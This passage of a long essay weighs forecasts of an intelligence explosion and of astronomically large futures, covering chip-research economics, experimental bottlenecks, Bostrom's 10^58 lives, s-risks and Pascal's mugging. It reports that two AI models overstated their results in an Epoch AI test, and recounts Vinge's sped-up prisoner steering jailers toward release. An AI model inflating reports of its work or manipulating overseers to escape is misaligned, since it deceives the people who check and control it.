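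Yudkowsky replied that afternoon that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that it did not describe a plausible future, and that nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the engineers' abilities. He called it a "least-case argument" because he had left out smarter minds, nanotechnology and quantum computing, all of which he expected to speed things up. He wanted to unsettle people who accepted that the world would be unrecognisable in a million years but assumed that it would change at a comfortable speed.

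Hanson replied that a lower bound needs a defence too, and that the scenario might be "greatly optimistic on other counts". His logic was right. Someone estimating the longest a drive to the airport could take can ignore the motorway but has to allow for traffic. Yudkowsky had left out several things that might speed up the doublings and at least two that might slow them down.

Yudkowsky declined to go further. He wrote that he could fake an elaborate graph from past trends, but that it would be "a statistical lie", and that equations of the kind economists love had never predicted the course of the human race. His refusal to invent precision was honest, but it meant that nobody could check the argument. Three days later Hanson told another member that defining intelligence was not the obstacle, because economists had reasonable measures of it and knew a lot about how it helps technology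 improve. People with intuitions about a Singularity had not tried to express them in those terms.

### The figures Hanson asked for

Hanson's question got a proper answer about twenty years later, when Bloom, Jones and colleagues counted the researchers behind Moore's Law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hanson had been right, since density had risen at about 35 percent a year throughout and the added researchers had not made the doublings come faster.

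Yet Yudkowsky's series survives this. Between 1971 and the mid-2010s there were about 21 doublings, and 1.15^21 is about 19, so each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research effort than the one before. The AIs in the recursion work twice as fast after each doubling. The next one therefore takes 1.15/2, or 0.575, of the time the last one took, where Yudkowsky had assumed half:

2 + 1.15 + 0.66 + 0.38 + … = 2/(1 − 0.575) ≈ 4.7 years

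Harder ideas delay the infinity by about eight months. They could prevent it only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the last, which over 21 doublings would have required two million times as much effort.

The real doublings did not speed up because chip companies got their extra research by hiring, and the people they hired thought no faster than their predecessors. Yudkowsky later illustrated this distinction in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a friend who buys one bond. The bond adds a little to the friend's income each year, but further earnings do not increase the income from that bond. A strong feedback loop would require using the proceeds to buy more bonds. Similarly, a faster chip speeds up an engineer's simulations but otherwise leaves the engineer's thinking unchanged, whereas each round of the recursion speeds up the whole designer. This is a good reply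 to Sullivan if the AIs do the engineers' whole job.

Economists write the same idea as an equation, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies to AI:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if doubling effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the return to research. If the technology is now doing the research, so that effort grows in step with it, growth accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1.

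An increase of 15 percent per doubling corresponds to an *r* of about 5. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a similar estimate of 5.2 for hardware research, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on graphics chip data from 2006 to 2022.

It matters whether the AIs get faster or just more numerous. If every gain in computing power went into extra AIs at the old speed, they would duplicate some of each other's work and get in each other's way. The central estimate of *λ* in *GATE* is 0.4, which means that doubling the research input makes progress about 32 percent faster. With that figure, each doubling takes about 80 percent as long as the last, and the series adds up to about ten years, which is much longer than four but still finite.

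Chips are a favorable case, however. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review by the economist Matt Clancy on What's New Under the Sun, also covers crops. Research effort on American corn rose six- to twentyfold, depending on the measure, while yields kept growing at about the same pace. Iowa yields have a little more than doubled since 1963, so a single doubling seems to have raised the required effort at least sixfold. Even if each doubling of yields also doubled the amount of thinking plant breeders could do, their progress would still slow down.

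Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chip density, but chip researchers also want chips to be cheaper and use less power, so the figures may overstate how quickly ideas got harder. Clancy calculates that the share of research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100 percent to about 5 to explain the whole trend, which he finds hard to believe. Any overstatement would not matter for the recursion, because the series would then add up to even less than 4.7 years.

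### Time in the factory

The recursion's other assumption is that a doubling waits only for thought. Suppose that a tenth of the first two years, about 2.4 months, goes on making the chips, and that this time stays the same however fast the designers think. Everything else shrinks as before. The *n*th doubling then takes

0.2 + 1.8 × 0.575^(*n* − 1) years

| | Yudkowsky's recursion | Ideas get 15 percent harder | Harder ideas and 2.4 months in the factory |
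|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second doubling | 12 months | 13.8 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 7.9 months | 9.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.4 days | 5 days | 2.5 months |
| A million times faster after | 4 years | 4.7 years | 8.2 years |
| Infinitely fast after | 4 years | 4.7 years | Never |

With a small fixed delay, every doubling takes at least 2.4 months, so infinitely many doublings can't happen in a finite time. An eighteenfold rise in research effort was not enough to rule that out.

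If faster thinking could not shorten a tenth of the two years computers take to double in speed, they could double at most five times a year. That would make them 32 times faster annually, compared with about 1.4 times under Moore's Law. But the tenth is an invented figure, and it may be too low. A wafer of advanced chips spends roughly three months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. If half of the two years were fixed, speed would double at most once a year, only twice the historical pace.

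Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job cannot go faster and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

If *f* is a tenth, designers who think a thousand times faster finish the job 9.9 times faster, and designers who think a million times faster finish it just under 10 times faster. Nearly all of the speed-up described in the previous sections is therefore wasted.

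Chip design has a similar history. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists ways engineers have shortened steps in the work since the 1980s, including automatic design checking, whole-system simulation and, since 2023, AI agents that write and repair designs. No single number describes how much faster chip development has become, because today's chips are much more complicated and the standards for accepting them have changed. The evidence for the AI agents lacks, among other things, successful finished chips.

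A company could try to avoid relying on chip factories by keeping its existing chips and improving only its software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this route, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, the workforce builds better AI systems, and those enlarge it again. But researchers still need computing time for experiments, and some of the most valuable work is hard to split among many people working at the same time.

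*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also accounts for the people research still needs. In its model, better AI speeds up research in two ways, by getting more out of the same chips and by taking over tasks that only humans could do. The slower of the two sets the pace in the long run. If software made every chip ten times more productive but a person still had to approve each experiment, experiments would soon pile up awaiting approval. Progress explodes only if the slower route advances faster than new ideas get harder to find.

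### Fast dogs and slow experiments

A sped-up mind might also run into its own limits, like Vinge's dog with its thousand years of thinking. In 1998 Vinge counted sped-up uploads as only "weak superhumanity". He liked uploading because it "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments", but he thought the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", even though outsiders would see a form of superhumanity.

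Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. In the 1993 essay he imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. He thought that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to release. But he also guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks at that speed would be about 57,000 years of thinking.

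The comparison with a sped-up dog is a better warning about some problems than others. Unlike dogs, people can write down what they learn. Ordinary human minds got from Newton's laws to spacecraft in under three centuries by building on each other's notes, so a human mind with a thousand years and good records might get a long way without becoming any cleverer. But much of that progress also depended on observing the world. An astronomer of 1600 who thought for a thousand years would still not have found the moons of Jupiter without a telescope.

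The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2008, calling the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His main example was ageing. He argued that no mind could work out how the human body fails just by reading everything biologists have published, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary facts. Somebody has to find them by experiment, and experiments on living things take days, months or years of calendar time. He thought the same was true of nuclear fusion.

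Drexler had offered an answer in *Engines of Creation*, more than twenty years before Kelly wrote. He argued that experiments need not be slow if they are small. The arm of a molecular assembler would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move back and forth about fifty million times faster. An engineer who thinks a million times faster than we do could therefore build and test tiny machines without getting bored. Yudkowsky relied on this answer, writing in 1998 that Drexler had "assured" him that fast infrastructure was possible. In his biblical parody of the debate, science fiction writers predict that "the superintelligent shall be laid low by lack of infrastructure".

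Drexler is right about experiments on molecular machines, if anyone can build the assemblers, but his argument doesn't extend to the experiments Kelly had in mind. A cell divides about once a day whatever the size of the laboratory, and smaller equipment won't shorten the twenty years it takes to learn whether a drug given at sixty prevents dementia at eighty. A reliable simulation of the patient would help, but biologists would need many slow experiments to learn that it was reliable. Kelly says little about how many current experiments are badly chosen, and a better thinker could skip those.

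### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad brought several of these objections together in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), where he disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours. He thinks a claim of sustained acceleration is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits will hold growth back, and that large increases in computing power have tended to produce modest gains in performance.

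His demand for strong evidence is reasonable, but past growth makes the claim somewhat less extraordinary. Hanson estimates, in figures Hutter quotes, that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. He thinks another such jump could bring a doubling every month or even every week. But there have been only two such jumps, and each led to a new steady rate, so they are a precedent for a sudden acceleration but not for growth that keeps accelerating until it becomes infinite.

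Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find relies on the finding that the same progress in chips now takes eighteen times as much research as it once did. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses the figure and accepts that progress in a field will very plausibly slow eventually. But it raises the possibility that automated research could increase output by far more than harder ideas reduce it. The arithmetic supports that reply for chips, because their *r* of 5 is well above the threshold of 1. Thorstad's point is stronger for a field like corn.

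The evidence on performance is hard to interpret. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, has published a graph of computer chess ratings since the 1980s that is close to a straight line, although computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. Thorstad makes a similar argument about chess and several other tasks. But on the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points higher should win 64 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A straight line in ratings therefore means exponential growth in a computer's odds against a fixed opponent. Whether the gains count as modest depends on what they are good for. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each gain helps the machine design its successor, which chess ratings do not measure.

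Thorstad also criticises the arguments in favour. Chalmers's version requires each increase in intelligence to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, at every step. Thorstad accepts that a somewhat cleverer designer might build a somewhat better machine, but replies that this is little evidence that the pattern would continue over many steps. He is right that nobody has shown it would. His own evidence of diminishing returns doesn't settle the question either, because it comes from research by people, whose brains did not improve with their inventions.

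AI researchers are divided. In a survey published in 2024, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Bottlenecks seem to me the strongest part of Thorstad's case, and they limit the speed of the explosion more clearly than its eventual extent.

### A century in a decade

The forecasts debated today are much smaller than a million years in a second. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI would let biologists make fifty to a hundred years' progress in five to ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Both forecasts imply a speed-up of about tenfold. By Amdahl's law,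 that is the limit when a tenth of research time cannot be shortened.

Amodei thinks progress would still be limited by the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Even with millions of AIs working at ten to a hundred times human speed, he expects biology to go only about ten times faster. He thinks that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology and that many of them could have come earlier. Biologists noticed the bacterial DNA sequences known as CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. Slow experiments don't explain most of that delay. He also thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes many patients.

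Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people, or very roughly 25-fold a year. They reach this estimate by multiplying several trends. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three.

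The forecast could hold even if ideas keep getting harder to find. If all technology behaved like chips, a century of progress would be fifty doublings, after which ideas would be about 1,100 times harder to find (1.15^50). Making that progress ten times faster would take ten times the effort, or about 11,000 times today's. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level about three years after matching the human contribution. If extra researchers help less than proportionately, with *λ* at 0.4, the effort needed rises to about 350,000 times today's and the wait to four years. But the forecast depends on the 25-fold growth lasting for years after AI matches human researchers, and on waiting making up no more than a tenth of the work.

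MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to accelerate most, and particle physics and drug development least, because experiments in the last two fields are slow or expensive. They also don't expect politics to keep up. They ask readers to imagine the last century compressed into the decade after 1925. In that scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having only 24 hours to decide would have led to a different and much riskier course.

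Human institutions also cause delays. After Pfizer and BioNTech had the results of their COVID vaccine trial, almost a month passed before the American drug regulator held its advisory meeting, possibly in part because a rule requires 15 days' public notice. Governments can change such rules in an emergency, unlike the growth rate of cells.

### The evidence of 2026

Mathematics is the fairest test of what thinking can achieve without laboratories. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or advanced about one in eleven. Enthusiasts predicted this kind of speed, and they had most reason to expect it in mathematics.

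Even in mathematics, some results had to wait to be checked. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. That left almost 400 for people to read, which would take one referee nearly eight years at a week each. The same models can write the missing code, but mathematics is unusual in having such a remedy.

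Laboratory scientists report more modest gains. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. If they put all of that time back into research, they would get about a fifth more done in a forty-hour week. About 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. This fits Kelly's argument that the time experiments take limits how much faster thinking can speed up science.

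The result most directly relevant to Yudkowsky's recursion comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. This looks more like the fast dog than the slow factory, because the models could run experiments but lacked the idea. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. Models have improved so quickly that the result may not hold for long.

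Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for the contrast with mathematics in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. A proof is right or wrong, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast the effects arrive. That argument is strongest for hospitals and governments, and weaker for an AI company, which can reorganise in a few weeks and has strong reasons to do so.

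Evidence from one such company points the other way. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it receives any further training. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

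A feedback loop would produce an acceleration like this, but so could a few good human ideas or a burst of spending. OpenAI said in its post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that the company did not think the avalanche had started. The difference would show up in the next few years of data. If AI had helped only once, the loss would go on falling at its new rate, but if each better model were helping to build the next one, the rate would keep rising until the models ran short of chips, experiments or something else that better thinking could not replace.

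## How do forecasts reach 10^58 lives, and what follows from such numbers?

The largest numbers in superlative futurology come from multiplying the number of stars people might reach by the number of minds each star could power. These forecasts cover billions of years, so the decades of delay that slow experiments and busy chip factories might cause hardly matter to them. The best-known estimate, by Nick Bostrom, is at least 10^58 human lives, or 10^47 for every person born so far.

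### Stars, computers and lives

Bostrom made his first estimate in 2003. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. He took it to contain 10^13 stars. He assumed that a computer built around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17:

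10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

So 10^38 simulated minds could run at once. If each lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or about 3 × 10^28 for each second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Of the three inputs, only the number of stars comes from astronomy. Bostrom took the 10^42 figure from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about planet-sized computers that engineers would build with the molecular machines Drexler had proposed. The figure for the brain came from futurists' estimates, and Bostrom noted that the true figure might be lower, which would allow more lives.

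Bostrom also gave a version without simulated minds. If each star could support ten billion biological people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and the loss would fall to about 3 × 10^13 lives a second. That is a million billion times fewer, but he thought his argument still held because the number was still huge.

His second estimate is in *Superintelligence*, and the forum post *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the passage. Here he asked how far self-copying probes could travel before the expansion of the universe carried the remaining galaxies out of reach. The answer depends on their speed, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a range of 10^18 to 10^20 stars. Bostrom then supposed that a tenth of the stars have a planet that people could live on, and that each planet holds a billion people for a billion years. With the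 higher number of stars and lives of a century, that makes

10^20 × 0.1 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 10^35 lives

To get from there to 10^58, he replaced the planets with computers. A Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star, would gather about 4 × 10^26 watts from a star like the Sun. With that power, a computer close to Landauer's limit on energy use could perform about 10^47 operations a second. Across 10^20 stars that each shine for 10^18 seconds, that comes to 10^85 operations. Emulating a brain for a hundred subjective years at 10^18 operations a second would take about 10^27 operations, so 10^85 would be enough for 10^58 such lives.

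| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable stars | 10^20 | Astronomy, if probes travel close to the speed of light and nobody else has taken the stars |
| Power of a star | 4 × 10^26 watts | Measured, for the Sun |
| Energy per operation | 3 × 10^-21 joules | A physical minimum, which no computer has come near |
| Time a star shines | 10^18 seconds | Theory of stars; three times the Sun's lifetime, but small stars last longer |
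| Operations to run one mind | 10^18 a second | A guess, since nobody has run one |
| Share of stars that people use for minds | All | Assumed |
| Chance that the minds are conscious and happy | 100 percent | Assumed |

Bostrom asks readers to picture the happiness of each life as a single teardrop of joy. The tears could "fill and refill the Earth's oceans every second" for a hundred billion billion millennia. His figure is conservative, since with tears of a twentieth of a millilitre the refilling would last about a hundred times longer.

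The speed-up factor doesn't affect the total, because a faster mind uses more operations per second but finishes its century of experience sooner. This assumes that a fast century counts for as much as a slow one.

At Landauer's limit, 10^18 operations a second would take about three milliwatts, so Bostrom's estimate assumes that engineers can run a copy of a brain on less than a six-thousandth of the power a real brain uses. If a copy needed 20 watts, as a brain does, the total would fall to about 10^54 lives, and with chips as efficient as Nvidia's H100 it would fall to about 4 × 10^49. Both totals are still enormous. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* uses the 2003 figure for a star's computing power and assumes that each star shines for only a billion years. It arrives at 10^54 years of good life, or roughly 10^52 centuries, by a method it calls "extreme handwaving".

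### How far the total falls

Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives drops to 10^35 without simulated minds. If humanity never leaves Earth, the planet could host about 10^16 people over the next billion years, according to an estimate of his cited on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists.

| Scenario | Lives |
|---|---|
| Simulated minds around every reachable star | 10^58 |
| Biological people around every reachable star | 10^35 |
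| Biological people throughout the Solar System | 10^27 |
| People on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 |
| People on Earth for a million years | 10^14 |
| People born so far | 10^11 |

The Solar System and million-year figures come from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), a report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Newberry stresses that Bostrom estimated how many people *could* exist, not how many a reasonable person should expect. Newberry calculated the expected number by multiplying the lives in each scenario by the chance of that scenario and adding up the results, which came to about 10^30.

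The largest scenarios dominate a sum like this even when they are very unlikely. Suppose someone is almost certain that people will stay on Earth for a million years and then die out, but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they will fill the Milky Way, where Newberry puts the total at 10^35 lives. That person's expected number of future lives is 10^29, almost all of them from the Milky Way scenario. Similarly, for someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that simulated minds are possible and will fill the universe, the expected number of such minds is still 10^46, far more than all the biological people in Bostrom's estimate.

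So it takes more than ordinary doubt to bring the number down. Newberry tried to show this with a reader who gives humanity one chance in 10,000 of settling the Solar System, rules out settlement beyond it, and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital people. His model still produced an estimate of 10^28 lives. The inputs he lists multiply to only about 10^23, but his model draws values from a range, and a few high draws could explain the gap. Even the lower figure is about a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

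Counting in human lives may be a weaker point in the estimate than its size. One commenter on the reprinted passage noted that Bostrom counts individuals like us, who are small, short-lived and live in communities. A future civilisation might instead consist of minds that merge, split and copy themselves, and it is hard to say how many human lives a swarm of them is worth. Others raised Hanson's suggestion that expanding alien civilisations may already be claiming the stars, and someone replied, "Sure, divide by 1000 or something". Dividing by 1000 is a reasonable response, since 10^55 lives would lead to the same conclusions as 10^58, but it wouldn't work if the aliens had left no stars for us.

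### Why the same sum can give bliss or torment

Bostrom ends the passage about the tears by writing that it is really important to make sure they are tears of joy. The multiplication cannot do that. It gives a number of lives, and the total value is

number of lives × average value of a life

Physics can help us estimate how many lives the future could hold, but not how good they would be. If 51 percent of 10^58 lives were good and the rest equally bad, the future would be better than an empty one by the equivalent of 2 × 10^56 good lives. If the percentages were reversed, it would be worse by the same amount.

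In 2003 Bostrom called it a "weak assumption" that the future lives would be worth living. People commonly think that most lives today are, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably make lives at least as good. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor agree that there will probably be more happiness than suffering, but they are much less confident. They write that most people prefer happiness to suffering, but that technology has so far made things worse for animals. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni reports that farmers killed at least ten billion land animals a year for meat in the 1970s and about seventy billion in 2020. Hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer, but people wanted cheap meat.

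Althaus and Gloor think a powerful AI could cause suffering in the same way, without malice. An AI with the goal of settling as many galaxies as possible might use huge numbers of worker robots and run detailed simulations of Earth's history for research. If some of the robots or simulated beings could suffer, an AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to spare them. Althaus and Gloor also describe a deliberate case, in which one side in a conflict threatens to create suffering because it knows the other side is compassionate.

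Althaus and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of suffering that is significant compared with all the future suffering we should expect. Their example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but there would be a hundred trillion unhappy beings for every person born so far. Althaus and Gloor count this as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, because humanity would still have achieved nearly all of its potential.

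Althaus and Gloor argue that no single story of this kind needs to be likely, because an AI would need only one reason to create suffering. If there were ten independent routes to such an outcome and each had a 5 percent chance, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of them happened. The arithmetic is right, and it is the reverse of the warning that a story with many probable steps is improbable as a whole. But nobody knows whether there are ten routes or whether 5 percent is a sensible chance for any of them. Althaus and Gloor also admit in a footnote that a careless AI might create happy minds by accident. They think accidental suffering is more likely because people value only a narrow range of things, so a mind created by accident would seldom be one we would value.

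The right response to this depends on how someone weighs happiness against suffering. A person who expects a thousand happy lives for every miserable one should be glad that humanity has a future if he thinks a hundred happy lives make up for a miserable one. If he thinks it takes ten thousand, he should expect the future to be worse than an empty universe. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing the risk of extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures, some of them horrible. They suggest that people who give suffering this much weight should try to make the horrible futures less likely, and urge them to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction.

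Some effective altruists had told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times more happiness than suffering. Althaus and Gloor found this far too confident. If someone gives even a 1 percent chance to a future with as much suffering as the good futures have happiness, their expected ratio of happiness to suffering cannot be above about a hundred to one.

The case for working on s-risks shares weak points with the case for working on utopia. DiGiovanni notes that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer, and if they can't, they presumably can't be happy either. He also accepts that it may be too hard to know which actions today will reduce suffering in the far future, which philosophers call cluelessness. He grants, too, that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He argues for working on s-risks because few people do, and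 because it may be easier to avoid the worst outcomes than to achieve the best. The two efforts can also conflict. Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* that measures to reduce one of these risks may increase another.

### From size to priority

A large future is not by itself a reason to act. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives the rest of the argument in two steps, and the second reverses the conclusion of the first.

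Bostrom first argued that if every second of delay in settling space loses 10^29 lives, then settling it one second sooner would do more good than any charity could. But delay is a small loss compared with never settling space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, so raising the chance of settling them by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding ten million years of delay. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!".

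This conclusion matters to others besides strict utilitarians, but it depends on several assumptions. Among them are that creating a happy person is good in the way that helping an existing person is, that a life counts for as much when trillions of others already exist, and that lives in the distant future count for nearly as much as lives today. Bostrom says that some discounting of the future would not change his conclusion, but the rate would have to be very low. At 1 percent a year, 10^58 lives 13,400 years from now would count for about as much as a single life today, and light takes longer than 13,400 years to reach the centre of our galaxy.

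Bostrom also considered people who reject the condition about creating lives and care only about those who exist or will exist anyway. For them, he wrote, extinction would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on the scale of poverty and disease but not one that outweighs everything else. But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of a Singularity or a breakthrough against ageing within our lifetimes below about 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts fail. Someone who survived until then might live for billions of subjective years. A 1 percent chance of a billion years is worth ten million years, far more than forty. On this view people should want the technology to arrive quickly, so that they are still alive to benefit from it.

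The failure of past forecasts is a good reason not to put the chance at zero, but a weak reason to put it at 1 percent. The more lives are at stake, the less the chance matters. With 10^35 lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 saves 10^15 lives in expectation, so someone who simply maximises expected lives should prefer it to saving a billion people from famine. With 10^58 at stake, the chance could be 10^23 times smaller and the conclusion would be the same.

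### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God, since the reward would be infinite if God exists. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, and that their infinite rewards cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) showed that the same problem arises with finite numbers, where this reply works less well.

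A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. The arrows are a way of writing enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. But a formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer it takes to describe, and 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write. The threat therefore grows much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky gives the example of a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a one. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

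Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he worried that an AI that made its decisions this way would, because it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat. He tried several solutions, such as ignoring very small probabilities or assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that need a huge amount of computing, but none satisfied him. Some readers thought the threat cancels out, since a lunatic with magic powers might just as well kill the people *because* you paid. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and that with a number this large, even a slight difference keeps the two possibilities from cancelling out.

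Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the puzzle into a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun. The mugger gets Pascal to admit a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal can expect to gain a hundred days by giving up one, and he hands over the wallet.

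Pascal gave a better answer earlier in the conversation, when the mugger raised his offer from 100 livres to 20,000 and Pascal said that the larger promise was less believable. If he had gone on to cut the probability at least as fast as the prize grew, no offer could have tempted him. He lost when he agreed to a single probability for every promise, "however extravagantly generous". Likewise, a forecaster shouldn't settle on a probability first and fill in a prize such as 10^58 lives afterwards. However, it isn't obvious why the probability should fall in exact proportion to the prize, since nothing in the physics of stars makes a universe with ten times as many of them ten times less likely.

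### Szabo's scams and the replies

In a 2012 post, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, complained about what he called Pascal's scams, movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. *Probability* (2013) reprints the opening of the post. If you had one chance in a thousand of winning a billion dollars, he wrote, it would naively seem worth spending up to nearly a million dollars' worth of effort on it. That could be sensible in a lottery, where the odds are known, but he argued that elsewhere a low probability almost always means that the evidence is scarce or poor, and the number is a way of expressing ignorance.

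According to a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, Szabo confirmed that he had believers in the Singularity in mind, including his colleague Robin Hanson. He also objected that anyone can make up a half-plausible catastrophe, and that sceptics are not then obliged to refute it or pay to prevent it.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the EA Forum, shows that poor evidence makes estimates vague and also makes the best-looking option look better than it is, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose a donor compares ten ordinary projects with ten speculative ones, and each of the twenty would save a hundred lives. The estimates for the ordinary projects are right to within 20 percent, while those for the speculative ones could be a hundred times too high or too low. The project with the highest estimate will almost certainly be a speculative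 one, with an estimate of several thousand lives. The donor can correct for this by trusting more speculative estimates less, but an estimate of 10^58 lives would need a drastic correction.

Defenders of expected value mostly reply that their case is nothing like the mugger's. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that people routinely insure against or prevent risks of one in a million. Driving a hundred miles carries roughly that risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a seat belt is a case of Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. If a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth 1,000 dollars to each of 300 million people, the vote has an expected value of 30,000 dollars to the country. The entry adds that people misuse the label when they apply it to any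 argument with high stakes, whatever the probability.

In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of the Singularity Institute likewise objected that its staff had explicitly rejected Pascalian arguments and thought the dangers of AI quite probable. A critic answered that it also had to be probable that the institute's own work would avert those dangers, and that nobody more capable would do so anyway.

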